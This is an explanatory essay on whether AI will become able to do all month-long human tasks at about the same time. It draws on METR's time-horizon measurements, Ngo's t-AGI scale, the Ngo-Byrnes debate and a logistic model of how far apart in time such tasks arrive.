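# Whether AI Will Master All Month-Long Human Tasks at About the Same Time

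## What a one-month task is, and what "at the same time" means

Forecasters often measure progress in artificial intelligence (AI) by the length of the tasks a system can complete, where length is the working time a person would need. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) puts this at about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Extending that trend eventually gives a predicted date for month-long tasks. The claim that AI will do *all* month-long tasks by that date is much stronger than the claim that it will do some, though the two are easy to confuse.

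Rewriting a large computer program in a different programming language and planning a conference for three hundred people would each take a competent person a month. The programmer has to make the new version give the same outputs as the old one, and can check this every few minutes by comparing the two. The organiser has to agree with the hosts on what the conference is for, find speakers, negotiate with the venue and deal with whatever goes wrong. The organiser spends much of the month working with other people and may not learn until the day of the conference whether the choices made in the first week were good.

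Some people might expect AI to become capable of both jobs at about the same time, because each takes a month. Others might expect it to be capable of the rewrite many years before the conference, because the two kinds of work are so different. They would disagree partly because they mean different things by a "month-long task" and by AI being able to do one.

### From t-AGI to time horizons

The habit of ranking AI systems by human time owes a good deal to Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI. Ngo (2023), in *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, objected to treating artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities) as a line that a system either has or has not crossed. He proposed a scale instead. A system is a *t-AGI* if, on most cognitive tasks, it beats most human experts who have time *t* for the task. Some of his examples:

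| Time *t* | Tasks on which a t-AGI would need to beat experts |
|---|---|
| 1 second | answering trivia questions, recognising objects, judging whether a sentence is grammatical |
| 1 minute | answering questions about a short text or video, looking up facts, justifying an opinion |
| 1 hour | sitting exams, writing short articles, diagnosing patients, giving legal opinions |
| 1 day | writing insightful essays, negotiating business deals, developing new apps, reviewing scientific papers |
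| 1 month | founding a startup, supervising large projects, becoming proficient in a new field, writing a new operating system, making scientific discoveries |

The time limit applies only to the human. Ngo set aside the question of how long the AI runs and how many copies of it work at once. He compared the AI with experts rather than laypeople because most people have hardly any experience of most tasks. The limit *t* is a time budget, so a few of the one-month examples are tasks that an expert may not finish. Few people could finish an operating system in a month, for instance, so a 1-month AGI has to beat whatever an expert would have produced after a month's work on one.

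METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a group that tests AI systems, turned this idea into a measurement. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take people from one second to thirty hours. One three-second task is to pick out which of four files is a shell script, and one eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run about thirty times faster. The researchers timed people on most of the tasks, then ran each AI system about eight times on every task and scored the results with a program. AI systems succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, so the researchers fitted a falling logistic curve to each system's results. A system's *50% time horizon* is the human task time at which the curve puts its success rate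 at 50%. Its *80% time horizon* is the shorter task time at which the curve puts that rate at 80%.

So time has a different role here than in Ngo's definition. Most METR tasks set a score to reach, and the time is how long people needed to reach it. For seven machine-learning research problems in the suite, people instead got eight hours each, and the AI has to match their average result. Much month-long work in ordinary life resembles those seven problems, in that it has no set endpoint and lasts a month because that is how long the client pays for.

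### Whose month?

All of this depends on the *human baseline*, the measured or estimated time that people need for a test task. METR hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI, and they earn bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others. The task's official length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average.

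Kwa and colleagues excluded failed attempts. In the largest of the three sets of tasks, 286 of about 460 attempts counted. They excluded failures because contractors often gave up for reasons that don't apply to machines, such as a pay scheme that rewarded moving on to an easier task. But counting only the people who finished makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data and found that accounting for failures lengthens the AI systems' horizons by 28 to 47%.

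The difficulty is more basic for tasks that take a month. A proper baseline would mean paying several professionals for a month each, and some of them would fail. The longest task in the 2025 suite took thirty hours, and 21 of the suite's tasks had only a researcher's estimate of the human time. In a note that METR (2026) published in January, one of the paper's main authors reported a colleague's worry that most of the longer tasks lack measured times. METR's later update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds far longer tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but the human times for those tasks are also estimates.

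The people behind the baselines are skilled in their field but new to the project. METR's page of current measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, compares them to a new hire or a freelancer. They lack *context*, such as memory of past bugs in the same program, familiarity with its code, and a sense of what the organisation cares about. Lacking context can make work much slower. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors a few real repair jobs from METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintain it. One fix that took a maintainer five minutes took a contractor 81.

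That ratio probably does not hold for longer work, because someone who stays on a project for a month stops being a newcomer, and the comparison covers only a handful of small repairs. If it did hold, a job that takes a newcomer a month would take an insider between nine and thirty-three hours. Either way, an estimate that a task takes a month is incomplete unless it specifies who is doing the task. Kwa and colleagues chose one month as their target partly because that is around when new employees begin to complete their training and produce enough value to justify their pay, so an AI with a one-month horizon might be able to pick up context as they do.

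A time horizon measures the difficulty of the work in human hours, not how long the AI runs. METR notes that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a system with a one-month horizon might finish a month-long task in days or less.

### One task, one month

Some work takes a month but isn't a month-long task. METR counts solving 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Searching ten million words of text for a few hidden facts isn't a month-long task either, because many people, or many copies of an AI, could split up the text and work without communicating. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier attempts can understand.

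A *one-month task* is a coherent piece of work that takes a qualified person about a month of working time and that nobody can trivially split into independent pieces. Readers can disagree about what counts as trivial. The program rewrite from the opening example divides fairly well into modules, once someone decides how the modules fit together. The conference also divides, until one part constrains another, as when the only available hall is too small for a speaker who has just accepted. A strict reader could exclude every job that divides at all, and the remaining jobs would be more alike. That reader might well expect AI to master month-long tasks closer together in time than a lenient reader would, even if the two agreed about AI.

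A one-month task is one that takes a month of labour. Kwa and colleagues put this at about 167 working hours, a twelfth of a 2,000-hour working year. They don't use the roughly 730 hours in a calendar month because people cannot work around the clock. The labour a task requires can also differ from the calendar time it takes. A biologist who spends four weeks growing cells and tends them for an hour a day does less than thirty hours of work. Four colleagues who share a project can do a month of labour in a week or so.

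That last case fits the measure poorly, because the measure counts what METR's January note calls *serial* human labour, meaning one person's consecutive working hours. According to the note, most human tasks lasting months require collaboration, while every task in METR's suite is self-contained. No task in the suite involves going back and forth with a person, so the note concludes that there is no right answer to whether a system with a horizon of years would replace an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager or one who gets none.

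A one-month time horizon differs from a 1-month AGI. METR's suite consists mainly of software and research tasks, and Kwa and colleagues note in a footnote that their forecast concerns a one-month horizon on software. Ngo's definition of a 1-month AGI covers most cognitive work, including conferences.

### Three claims about timing

Imagine a long list of one-month tasks, with a date beside each for when AI first becomes able to do it. The calendar time between the early dates and the late ones is the *spread*. One could measure it from the date by which AI can do a tenth of the list to the date by which it can do nine tenths. Three claims about the spread are easy to confuse:

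1. One-month tasks all become possible at about the same time.
2. One-month tasks become possible closer together than one would expect without considering their length.
3. The length of a task is a poor guide to when it becomes possible.

Ngo made the "closer together" claim in a 2023 exchange with the researcher Steven Byrnes, who thought that what a person does during the month matters a great deal. A casual reader of a forecast is likely to infer the "same time" claim.

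To see how the claims differ, suppose that AI becomes able to do intellectual tasks of every length, from a minute to a year, over a period of thirty years. If the one-month tasks take up six of those years, they do not arrive at the same time in any ordinary sense, and a company that planned as if they did would make expensive mistakes. But knowing a task's length still helps a forecaster greatly, because it narrows the range from thirty years to six. If the one-month tasks take up twenty-five years, knowing the length helps very little. If they take up fifteen, Ngo's side and Byrnes's side could both reasonably claim to have been right.

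"Closer than one would expect" also depends on what one knew beforehand. Someone may learn a lot from hearing that a task takes a month if they know only that it is intellectual work, but much less if they already know that it is a programming job with a quick test for whether the program works. A fair test of the "closer together" claim has to state which of these starting points it uses.

### When AI can "do" a task

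The dates on the imagined list depend on the success rate one demands as well as on the tasks. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons to be four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. On those figures, a system that just reaches one month at 50% would reach only 28 to 42 hours at 80%, or about a working week. Dating the program rewrite by the 50% standard and the conference by the 80% standard would therefore produce a gap between them even if AI were equally good at both. In its January note, METR mentions tasks that are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or higher, and estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks at each length.

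A 50% success rate can mean that the AI can do half of the tasks, or that it gets each task right half of the time. In practice it is a mixture of the two. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and was inconsistent on the rest. So GPT-5 still could not do some tasks of that length, regardless of its average success rate.

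The length of a task also depends on how good the result has to be. When METR's maintainers graded repairs to their software, they gave full marks to a fix they could accept as it stood and a quarter of the marks to one that needed changes first. One contractor spent nearly two hours on a job that takes a maintainer twenty minutes, and got a quarter of the marks. Whether that counts as doing the task depends on the standard. For a conference, there may be no agreed standard. Lee points out that in real workplaces people can disagree, even after a task is over, about whether somebody did it well.

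Finally, Ngo's definition requires only *most* cognitive tasks, so a 1-month AGI could still be unable to do a large minority of one-month tasks. "All" is a much stricter standard, because it isn't met until AI can do the last task. Suppose AI became able to do ninety of a hundred one-month tasks during 2028 and the other ten in 2040. The spread would be within a year for the first ninety tasks but twelve years for all hundred.

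## The arguments for and against expecting month-long tasks to arrive together

Ngo made the "closer together" prediction in the comments under *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, near the end of a long exchange with Byrnes, who works on AI safety and studies how the brain learns. Byrnes first objected that Ngo's scale counts the time a person spends on a task but not the years spent learning to do it. The physicist Edward Witten can answer hard questions about string theory in a second, using intuitions that took him years to build. A chess grandmaster who looks at a position for one second would easily beat GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Both are one-second tasks on Ngo's scale, and he thought AI had already reached that level.

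Byrnes preferred to measure a task's difficulty as Cal Newport does in his book *Deep Work*, by how many months it would take to train a smart recent graduate with no background in the field to do it. He replaced the graduate with someone who has read the entire internet, since a large language model (LLM, the kind of AI behind chatbots) starts with roughly that knowledge. By this measure, much programming is easy, because such a person has seen something like it before. It would be hard to work out how a strange machine works if nobody has described it, because even this person would have to spend weeks taking it apart and putting it back together.

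He had done something similar when he helped with the early design of a new kind of lidar, a device that measures distance with laser light. He spent a month or two working out how to think about it, and by the end he had a set of concepts that fitted only this device. If someone suggested a weaker laser, he could immediately list what would get better and what would get worse, which he couldn't have done without the earlier work.

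Ngo replied that Newport's yardstick gives the wrong result for several things AI could not do in 2023, such as summarising a whole book or spending a month planning an event, because a graduate needs no training for either. He said his own framework already covered the lidar example, since a month of new lidar research is a one-month task and therefore needs a 1-month AGI. He objected only to testing an AI on the exact questions that one expert had just spent a month on, which he thought was an unfair comparison.

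Ngo and Byrnes didn't settle the Witten case. Ngo suspected the example was cherry-picked, since most human knowledge is on the internet somewhere. Byrnes suggested letting Witten choose a question that no AI could answer, and then answer it himself. Ngo said an AI could also choose a question that no human could answer in one second. Byrnes thought the time limit made that cheating, because GPT-4 would fail Witten's question even with a thousand years to think. Ngo thought the whole point of the framework was to compare an AI that has unlimited time with a human who has little.

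Ngo's treatment of the lidar keeps length usable as a measure, but only by counting the preparation as part of the task. By the same rule, Witten's one-second answer becomes a task of many years. The length of a task then depends on how much of a person's past one counts.

Byrnes finally argued that what a person does during the month matters a lot. He wrote that summarising a 10,000-page book "could come pretty soon", if AI could not do it already, but that a month of novel lidar research was "forever beyond LLMs" and would need new algorithms. He added that Ngo had never claimed AI would master all one-month tasks simultaneously, and that he was objecting to a slight "vibe" in the post. Ngo accepted that he was implicitly predicting that AI would master these tasks closer together than one would expect without his framework, though not all at once.

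### The passable summary and the expert's summary

Ngo disagreed that the book was an easy case. He agreed that AI would soon summarise long books passably, because the task is not very "sharp", by which he meant that the returns to skill are gradual. A summary that misses a subplot is still useful, whereas a single false step can make a mathematical proof worthless. But Ngo expected AI to take much longer to beat the summary that a median expert would write in a month, because the expert would explore the book's ideas and the connections between them, much as Byrnes had explored the lidar.

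How far apart month-long tasks arrive depends partly on the standard AI must meet. On a task like summarising a book, AI reaches a passable result well before an expert one. On a task with a sharp line between success and failure, it reaches both standards at nearly the same time. Byrnes used the lower standard to date book summaries, while Ngo's definition of a t-AGI uses the higher one, which moves them later and closer to lidar research. However, this only delays the early tasks. If lidar research really is beyond LLMs, a stricter standard for summaries does not make it arrive any sooner.

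The book in the example is also too long. At a minute a page, the expert would need 167 hours to read 10,000 pages, which is the entire working month and leaves no time to explore anything. (Ngo refers to a book of 10,000 *words* in his reply, presumably by mistake.) His argument works better for a book of 1,000 pages, which leaves more than three weeks for thinking.

Byrnes mentioned in a parenthesis another reason for calling the book easy, which is that people can do the work in parallel. A hundred readers could each summarise a hundred pages and pass their notes to an editor. The lidar work can't be split this way, because the ideas Byrnes had in the fourth week depended on those from the third. If one-month tasks exclude work that can be trivially split, they exclude the passable summary, which was Byrnes's easy example. They still include the expert's summary, because something on page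 9,000 may change the meaning of a scene on page 40, and a reader assigned only a hundred pages would not notice.

The issue came up again in 2026, when Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research reported in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that AI was completing software jobs that would take people months. A commenter on Greenblatt's post thought the main reason was that these jobs are easy to break up and delegate. The commenter suggested instead measuring how long each person would have to stay on the project if you could hire as many people as you liked. By that measure, the AI's horizon on these jobs might be a few days or a week. Greenblatt thought this reasonably likely.

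Measuring tasks this way would probably narrow the spread, because many of the early successes would turn out to be short tasks. It could also make the claim circular. If people call a task short whenever AI manages it early, the remaining one-month tasks will arrive together by definition. To avoid this, researchers have to work out how well a task splits among people before they try it on an AI.

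### Reasons to expect one-month tasks close together

Ngo ranked tasks by length mainly because he thought coherence over time was a very difficult problem that most long tasks share. The longer an LLM works on something, the further it gets from the situations it was trained on. The conference organiser must remember in the fourth week what the hosts agreed to in the first, and the programmer must remember why the program is structured as it is. If failing to stay coherent is what stops AI from doing either job, fixing that one weakness would make both possible at about the same time.

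As further evidence that coherence is hard, Ngo noted that people still struggle with it, even though evolution presumably selected strongly for it. One commenter doubted that our ancestors needed to stay coherent for more than a day, and another replied that they had to plan months ahead where to live and hunt. A third said that evolution has shaped lasting attachments and habits for a very long time, but has had perhaps 50,000 years to shape our ability to carry out complicated abstract plans. If the third commenter is right, people's struggles with long projects are only weak evidence that such projects will be hard for machines.

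A bigger problem for the coherence argument is that a shared obstacle makes tasks arrive together only if it is the last obstacle for most of them. An AI that never forgot anything could still be bad at negotiating. Greenblatt found, for example, that AI's "taste" and "judgment" (its ability to make good decisions in cases that aren't straightforward) were improving substantially more slowly than its general ability to do work. Poor judgment was the biggest obstacle in the small research projects he was trying to automate. He also estimated that AI's 50% horizon was about 20 times longer on easily checked software tasks that need no new ideas than on METR's tasks, a gap that task length alone would not predict.

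In the comments on Ngo's post, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI 2027 forecast, argued that once AI was really good at all tasks of about 2,000 seconds (33 minutes), a bit more scaling and tuning would quickly extend its ability to much longer ones. He thought AI that good would also speed up AI research, which would bring the longer tasks even sooner. Ngo's rough guess was that task length would grow at a steady rate, whereas Kokotajlo expected the growth to accelerate.

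If Kokotajlo is right, AI will go from half-hour tasks to month-long ones within a year or so. The month-long tasks would then arrive close together, but the one-week tasks and probably many of the one-year tasks would arrive in the same period. Knowing how long a task takes a human would therefore help very little in predicting when AI will be able to do it.

Kokotajlo's argument also assumes an AI that can do nearly *all* relevant intellectual tasks of half an hour or less, which is a stronger condition than a half-hour horizon on a test. In *Where's my ten minute AGI*, Anson Ho (2025) asked why AI had automated so little real work if it could do hour-long tasks. Ho pointed out that most emails take less than an hour to write, yet people were still writing them. If AI can pass METR's hour-long tests but can't do many ordinary ten-minute jobs, the test results don't show that it meets Kokotajlo's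 condition.

Some people think long tasks are just chains of short ones. A commenter on *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 and 2025 so far* wrote that they finish long projects by doing a series of small tasks, none longer than a day, and that deciding what to do next is itself one of those tasks. So a team of AI agents that is good enough at short tasks should at some point become capable of much longer ones. Someone replied that being able to do every part of a job doesn't mean knowing what the parts are. This seems right for the lidar task, where most of the month went into finding out what the questions were. It is less of a problem for the program rewrite, because the old program already shows what the new one has to do.

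Ngo thought a 1-year AGI, the top of his scale, would beat people at basically everything. He reasoned that even much longer projects, such as proving Fermat's last theorem, almost always break down into pieces that don't need the full context.

Others think length stops mattering at a much shorter horizon. Nikola Jurkovic's *How likely is dangerous AI in the short term* (2025) assumed that an AI would need a horizon of at least one working year to cause a catastrophe. A commenter replied that writing a billion words of fiction also takes more than a year, and that what matters is the "irreducible" horizon, set by the hardest indivisible part of the task. The commenter thought it plausible that the first AIs to do one-month tasks reliably would be no more limited by length than people are, and possible but unlikely that this would already be true at one week.

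Greenblatt describes a mechanism that could make month-long tasks arrive together. An AI that notices its mistakes and recovers from them can keep going indefinitely, so beyond some point each doubling of its time horizon comes more easily than the last. But this only works if the AI can notice its mistakes, and a conference organiser's mistakes may stay hidden for weeks. Greenblatt therefore thinks AI reaches this point sooner on software that is easy to check. Even an AI with no limit on task length could lack some other ability that a particular month-long task requires.

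### Whether long tasks need long training

Kokotajlo expected that AI could become good at long tasks by training mostly on short ones, with a little practice on long ones. He described this as his main disagreement with Ajeya Cotra, Paul Christiano and Rohin Shah, three other researchers who think about AI timelines. As he understood them, they thought AI would need lots of training on long tasks. He roughly estimated that training transformative AI would take about 10^29 arithmetic operations on his view and something like 10^36 on theirs, or ten million times as many.

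Ngo's reasons for his framework were closer to Cotra's side. He argued that training on long tasks takes more computing power and more real time, so developers can't gather as much data. If every one-month task needs month-long practice, then AI should master one-month tasks well after one-day tasks, and a task's length would help predict when AI will master it.

But this argument also gives a reason to expect month-long tasks to arrive far apart, because some are much easier to practise than others. An AI can attempt a program rewrite thousands of times, with a computer scoring each attempt, but nobody can run a thousand real conferences to see which go well. If long practice is necessary, the tasks that developers can simulate and score should arrive first, possibly by many years. Kokotajlo's view avoids this difficulty only if the skills AI learns on short tasks carry over to organising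 people as well as to writing software.

Cotra, who now works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) that her software engineering forecasts from that January already felt much too conservative. This is some evidence for Kokotajlo's side, but software engineering is the kind of work that is easiest to practise.

### Knowledge built up during the month

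Byrnes later developed the idea behind the lidar example in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), which argues that an LLM's understanding is in its *weights*, the numbers set during training, which normally stay fixed afterwards. New information it receives during a job goes into its *context window*, the text it can take into account at one time. A month of work changes a person's brain, whereas an LLM finishes the month with the same weights and more text in its context window.

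To show why this might matter, Byrnes imagines training an LLM on text that contains no linear algebra or anything that depends on it, then putting linear algebra textbooks in its context window. He predicts that the LLM could not answer tricky questions that go beyond the books. The explanation of an eigenvector only makes sense to someone who already understands matrices, and an LLM has a fixed number of processing steps to make sense of everything before it produces the next piece of text. Writing notes to itself would not help, because it would have to understand the notes from scratch too. A human student would also find the books unintelligible at first, but would come to understand them after some weeks.

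A commenter agreed that current LLMs would fail this test but did not accept that the obstacle was permanent. The commenter argued that an LLM can write down a partial insight and read it back, so it can reason through far more steps than it takes to produce each word. With enough training, it might learn to write explanations that it can absorb quickly. Byrnes answered that the textbooks already contain good explanations. The commenter also doubted that automating AI research would take much such learning, because the field already has most of the concepts it needs.

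Nobody had run the experiment when Byrnes wrote. He cited the billions of dollars that companies spend on training data each year as a sign that LLMs get their understanding from training. That spending also fits the simpler theory that an AI is more useful when it knows more.

Other people think the problem is mostly that context windows are too small. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long-context inference* estimates that a million tokens (pieces of words or images) can hold about half an hour of computer work recorded as screenshots, and ten million about six hours. At that rate, a working month would need roughly 280 million. If text and audio are enough, Epoch AI thinks around 40 million tokens might hold several months of experience. Byrnes would not expect a larger window to help with the lidar, since he thinks no context window could turn GPT-2 into GPT-5. But according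 to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said there was some evidence that continual learning is "not as difficult as it seems", and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

One of the month-long tasks on Ngo's list is "becoming proficient in a new field," and Byrnes's theory implies that an LLM could do this for some fields but not others. Byrnes thinks an LLM can already imitate someone who has spent a month learning introductory category theory, a branch of mathematics, because the textbooks were in its training data. It could not do the same for a field that nobody has written about yet. He is also unimpressed by success on METR's eight-hour tasks, because he thinks a person who had read two billion lines of code could do them without learning anything new.

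Task length still matters somewhat on this account. Byrnes allows that future LLMs might reproduce what a group of geniuses could work out in a minute, but not what the group could work out in a hundred years. People can learn more in a month than in a day, so a larger share of month-long tasks than of day-long tasks should depend on new knowledge.

His view has changed little since 2023, though he now states it more carefully. He warns readers not to conclude that LLMs can't scale to superintelligence, and he expects someone will eventually invent an AI that really keeps learning. So a future AI might be able to do the lidar research even if LLMs can't. Ngo did not reply in the thread when another commenter suggested revisiting his predictions in light of METR's results.

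### Whether time measures difficulty at all

Adam Scholl (2025), in *The "Length" of "Horizons"*, objects more generally, doubting that hours can serve as a common unit for tasks that are difficult in very different ways. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory, and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage. Scholl asks whether it makes sense to call Amundsen's achievement three fifths as hard. Digging a canal across Mexico by hand would take enormous physical effort, while persuading Vladimir Putin to end the war in Ukraine is difficult because of who he is.

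One commenter replied that examples like the canal are long but repetitive, and so irrelevant to the work AI research needs. The commenter argued that for non-repetitive work, human time is a reasonable proxy for how much searching and model-building a problem requires. The examples of Shannon and Amundsen are harder to dismiss as repetitive.

Scholl also argued that if time horizon measures how capable an agent is, it should help explain why Isaac Newton achieved more than other people. Scholl doesn't see how it would. A commenter thought this test asked too much, because AI and human minds may have different weak points. Working memory, for example, explains a lot of the variation between people, but it might explain almost none among aliens who all had vast amounts of it. Scholl accepted that AI might need different measures, but noted that nearly all the evidence about capable agents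 still comes from humans.

Other commenters defended the measure on practical grounds. As LLMs grow, they get better at predicting text and at a wide range of other tasks, though nobody has derived this link from first principles. Task length might work the same way. Scholl replied that the evidence for LLM scaling is much stronger, and that METR's tasks all have precise, automatically checkable solutions, which makes it possible to train AI on them.

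Scholl's examples refute the claim that AI will master all month-long tasks at about the same time, but Ngo needs only the weaker claim that AI will master them closer together than a random selection of tasks. That holds if length is correlated with difficulty. Scholl grants that longer tasks are often harder when everything else is equal, but he questions how often everything else is equal.

### What each side predicts

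Ngo and Byrnes both expect AI to produce a passable summary of the long book before it can do the lidar research, so seeing that order would do little to show which of them is right. They disagree about what else AI will be able to do by the time it can do the lidar research. On Byrnes's account, there could be years in which AI can do familiar work that takes people a month, or even a year, but still fails at two weeks of work on a device that nobody has written about. Ngo's framework implies that such cases should be uncommon. It also implies that a task's length should help predict when AI will master it, even once the kind of work is known, so AI should master a month of lidar research and a month of event planning closer together than the difference between the two jobs would suggest.

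If Byrnes is right, a new learning algorithm could suddenly enable AI to do many kinds of novel research, including projects of quite different lengths. Kokotajlo also expects AI to master tasks of different lengths in quick succession, but he expects this to result from skill on half-hour tasks. Scholl makes no competing forecast, but he thinks progress on simple tasks is little guide to when AI will master difficult ones.

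The linear algebra experiment would test part of this without requiring AI to do a month of lidar research. Byrnes predicts that the LLM would fail however many textbooks it had. If it learned the subject from its context window and then solved problems that the textbooks don't cover, he would lose his main reason for putting the lidar task in a separate class from the book task.

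## What the statistical model of task length implies about the spread of dates

Ngo predicted that AI would master one-month tasks closer together in time than one would otherwise expect, but he didn't say how close. For software tasks, the curve METR fits to its test results gives a rough estimate. The spread depends on how steeply the curve falls around the 50% time horizon.

### The length slope

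In the model that Kwa and colleagues use, the chance *p* that an AI system completes a task is

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · log₂(*h*/*t*)))

*t* is the time the task takes a person, and *h* is the system's 50% time horizon. The logarithm is the number of doublings from *t* to *h*. It is 3 for a task an eighth as long as the horizon, 0 for a task equal to it, and −1 for a task twice as long. The *length slope* β sets how much each doubling affects the result, which the rest of the formula keeps between 0 and 1.

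The slope is easiest to understand through odds. Each time the task doubles in length, the odds of failure grow by a factor of exp(β). METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average β of roughly 0.6 for METR's software and research tasks, which makes the factor about 1.8. A system has even odds on a task at its horizon, so on a task twice as long it fails 1.8 times for every success, a success rate of 35%. (Papers that use natural logarithms give the same curve a slope of 0.87.)

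The success rate falls quite gradually as tasks get longer. By the formula, a system with a ten-hour horizon would complete about 12% of hundred-hour tasks, which are 3.3 doublings longer than its horizon, and would still fail about 12% of one-hour tasks, which are 3.3 doublings shorter. The formula gives 80% success on tasks 2.3 doublings shorter than the horizon, or about a fifth as long, which agrees with the 80% horizons that Kwa and colleagues measured.

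### From a curve to a range of dates

The curve describes one system attempting tasks of many lengths. One can get dates from it by holding the task length at a month and letting the horizon grow. Suppose for now that each task has a fixed difficulty, so that a given system either always completes it or always fails. A 12% success rate on month-long tasks then means the system can do 12% of them, and the curve gives the share that AI can do at each horizon.

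Rearranging the formula gives the horizon at which AI can do a share *p* of the tasks of length *t*:

log₂ *h* = log₂ *t* + ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) / β

The last term is −3.7 for a tenth of the tasks and +3.7 for nine tenths. AI can therefore do a tenth of the month-long tasks when its horizon is 3.7 doublings short of a month, and nine tenths when it is 3.7 doublings past a month. The horizon doubles 7.3 times between those dates.

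The calendar time depends on how long each doubling takes. Kinniment and colleagues estimate the recent doubling time at 3.6 months, while Kwa and colleagues found that it was about seven months from 2019 to early 2025.

| Share of month-long tasks AI can do | 50% horizon needed | Months since the 10% date, if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months | Months since the 10% date, if it doubles every 7 months |
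|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13 hours | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 167 hours | 13 | 26 |
| 90% | 2,100 hours (about one working year) | 26 | 51 |
| 99% | 34,000 hours (about 17 working years) | 41 | 79 |

The spread is therefore about two years at the faster pace and more than four at the slower one. A system with a one-month horizon can do only half of the month-long tasks. To do 99% of them, it would need a horizon of 17 working years, as the last row shows.

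In the model, the spread measured in doublings doesn't depend on task length. Subtracting the 10% version of the formula from the 90% version removes log₂ *t*, which appears in both, and leaves 2 ln 9 / β, or 4.39/β. Month-long tasks therefore have the same spread of 7.3 doublings as minute-long ones, although the period begins later.

That period is long enough to overlap with the periods for tasks of other lengths. An eight-hour task and a one-month task are only 4.4 doublings apart, so by the time AI can do nine tenths of the day-long tasks, it can already do almost 40% of the month-long ones. Task length still narrows the range of dates considerably. The horizon doubles about 24 times between the date when AI can do a tenth of the one-minute tasks and the date when it can do nine tenths of the one-year tasks. Going from a tenth to nine tenths of the month-long tasks takes less than a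 third of those doublings. For tasks like METR's, the model contradicts the "same time" claim and gives some support to Ngo's weaker one.

Faster progress narrows the spread of dates, because each doubling of task length takes fewer months. If progress keeps accelerating, as Kokotajlo expects, AI will master month-long tasks over a shorter period than it did minute-long tasks. But the gap between mastering day-long and month-long tasks will shrink as well, so forecasters will be no better able to predict from length which tasks AI will master first.

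### Why the real spread is probably narrower

Some of the curve's width comes from luck, but the calculation attributes all of it to lasting differences between tasks. In METR's example of GPT-5, the model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for about a third of the tasks near its horizon, which shouldn't happen if a system either can or can't do each task.

On the other hand, luck can't explain most of the curve. If all these tasks were equally hard for their length, GPT-5 would have had a 44% to 59% chance of succeeding at each one. Six attempts at the same task would then have all succeeded or all failed less than 5% of the time, but GPT-5's attempts did so on about two thirds of the tasks. The same is true of other systems. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) calculates that about 60% of all sets of repeated attempts should have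 the same result throughout if only length mattered, but 83% do in METR's data.

GPT-5's results also give a rough estimate of how long one task stays in the mixed group. GPT-5 completed a third of the tasks reliably and two thirds at least some of the time. On METR's curve, going from one third to two thirds takes 2.3 doublings, or about eight months at the faster pace. That delay is noticeable for anyone waiting for AI to become reliable at a particular job, but removing it only narrows the spread from 7.3 doublings to about seven, because independent sources of variation combine by their squares and the smaller one contributes little.

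Errors in the human times matter more. In a March research note, METR (2026) estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses are within a factor of four. If guesses for month-long tasks are that accurate, one in five tasks labeled "one month" really takes less than about a week or more than four months. Some of the apparent spread among month-long tasks therefore comes from differences in their true lengths. Removing both the luck and the timing errors leaves a spread of about six doublings, or 22 months at the faster pace. This narrower range applies to tasks that really take a month, so the wider range still applies for a forecaster who has only the guesses.

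The slope is also uncertain. In its March note, METR puts the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and the note's figures imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. That is a tenth of the 50% horizon, rather than the usual fifth. A ratio of one tenth corresponds to a slope of about 0.41 and a spread of almost 11 doublings, or 38 months.

However, much of this comes from a few failures on very easy tasks. The formula predicts almost certain success on tasks that take seconds, so even occasional failures on them flatten the entire fitted curve. When METR counted Opus 4.6 as succeeding at every task under 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell to nine hours and the 80% horizon rose to more than two hours. The slope then becomes at least 0.64, and the spread falls below seven doublings. It seems odd that careless mistakes on short tasks should add a year to the estimated spread of dates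 for month-long ones. METR had already warned in January that the curve has too few parameters to fit its top and bottom separately.

One remedy is to give all systems the same slope. This predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than the other alternatives METR tried in the March note. A shared slope puts the 80% horizon for Opus 4.6 at a little under a fifth of its 50% horizon, which brings the slope back to almost 0.6.

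The best evidence for a wider spread comes from *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, which Jonas Moss posted in February 2026. Moss modeled each task's difficulty as the average for its length plus a random amount. If horizons keep growing at a steady rate, then under this model AI reaches 50% success on month-long tasks in September 2028. It reaches 80% on a month-long task of *average* difficulty only five months later, but it doesn't reach 80% on a randomly chosen month-long task until October 2030, because the hardest tasks lower the success rate so much.

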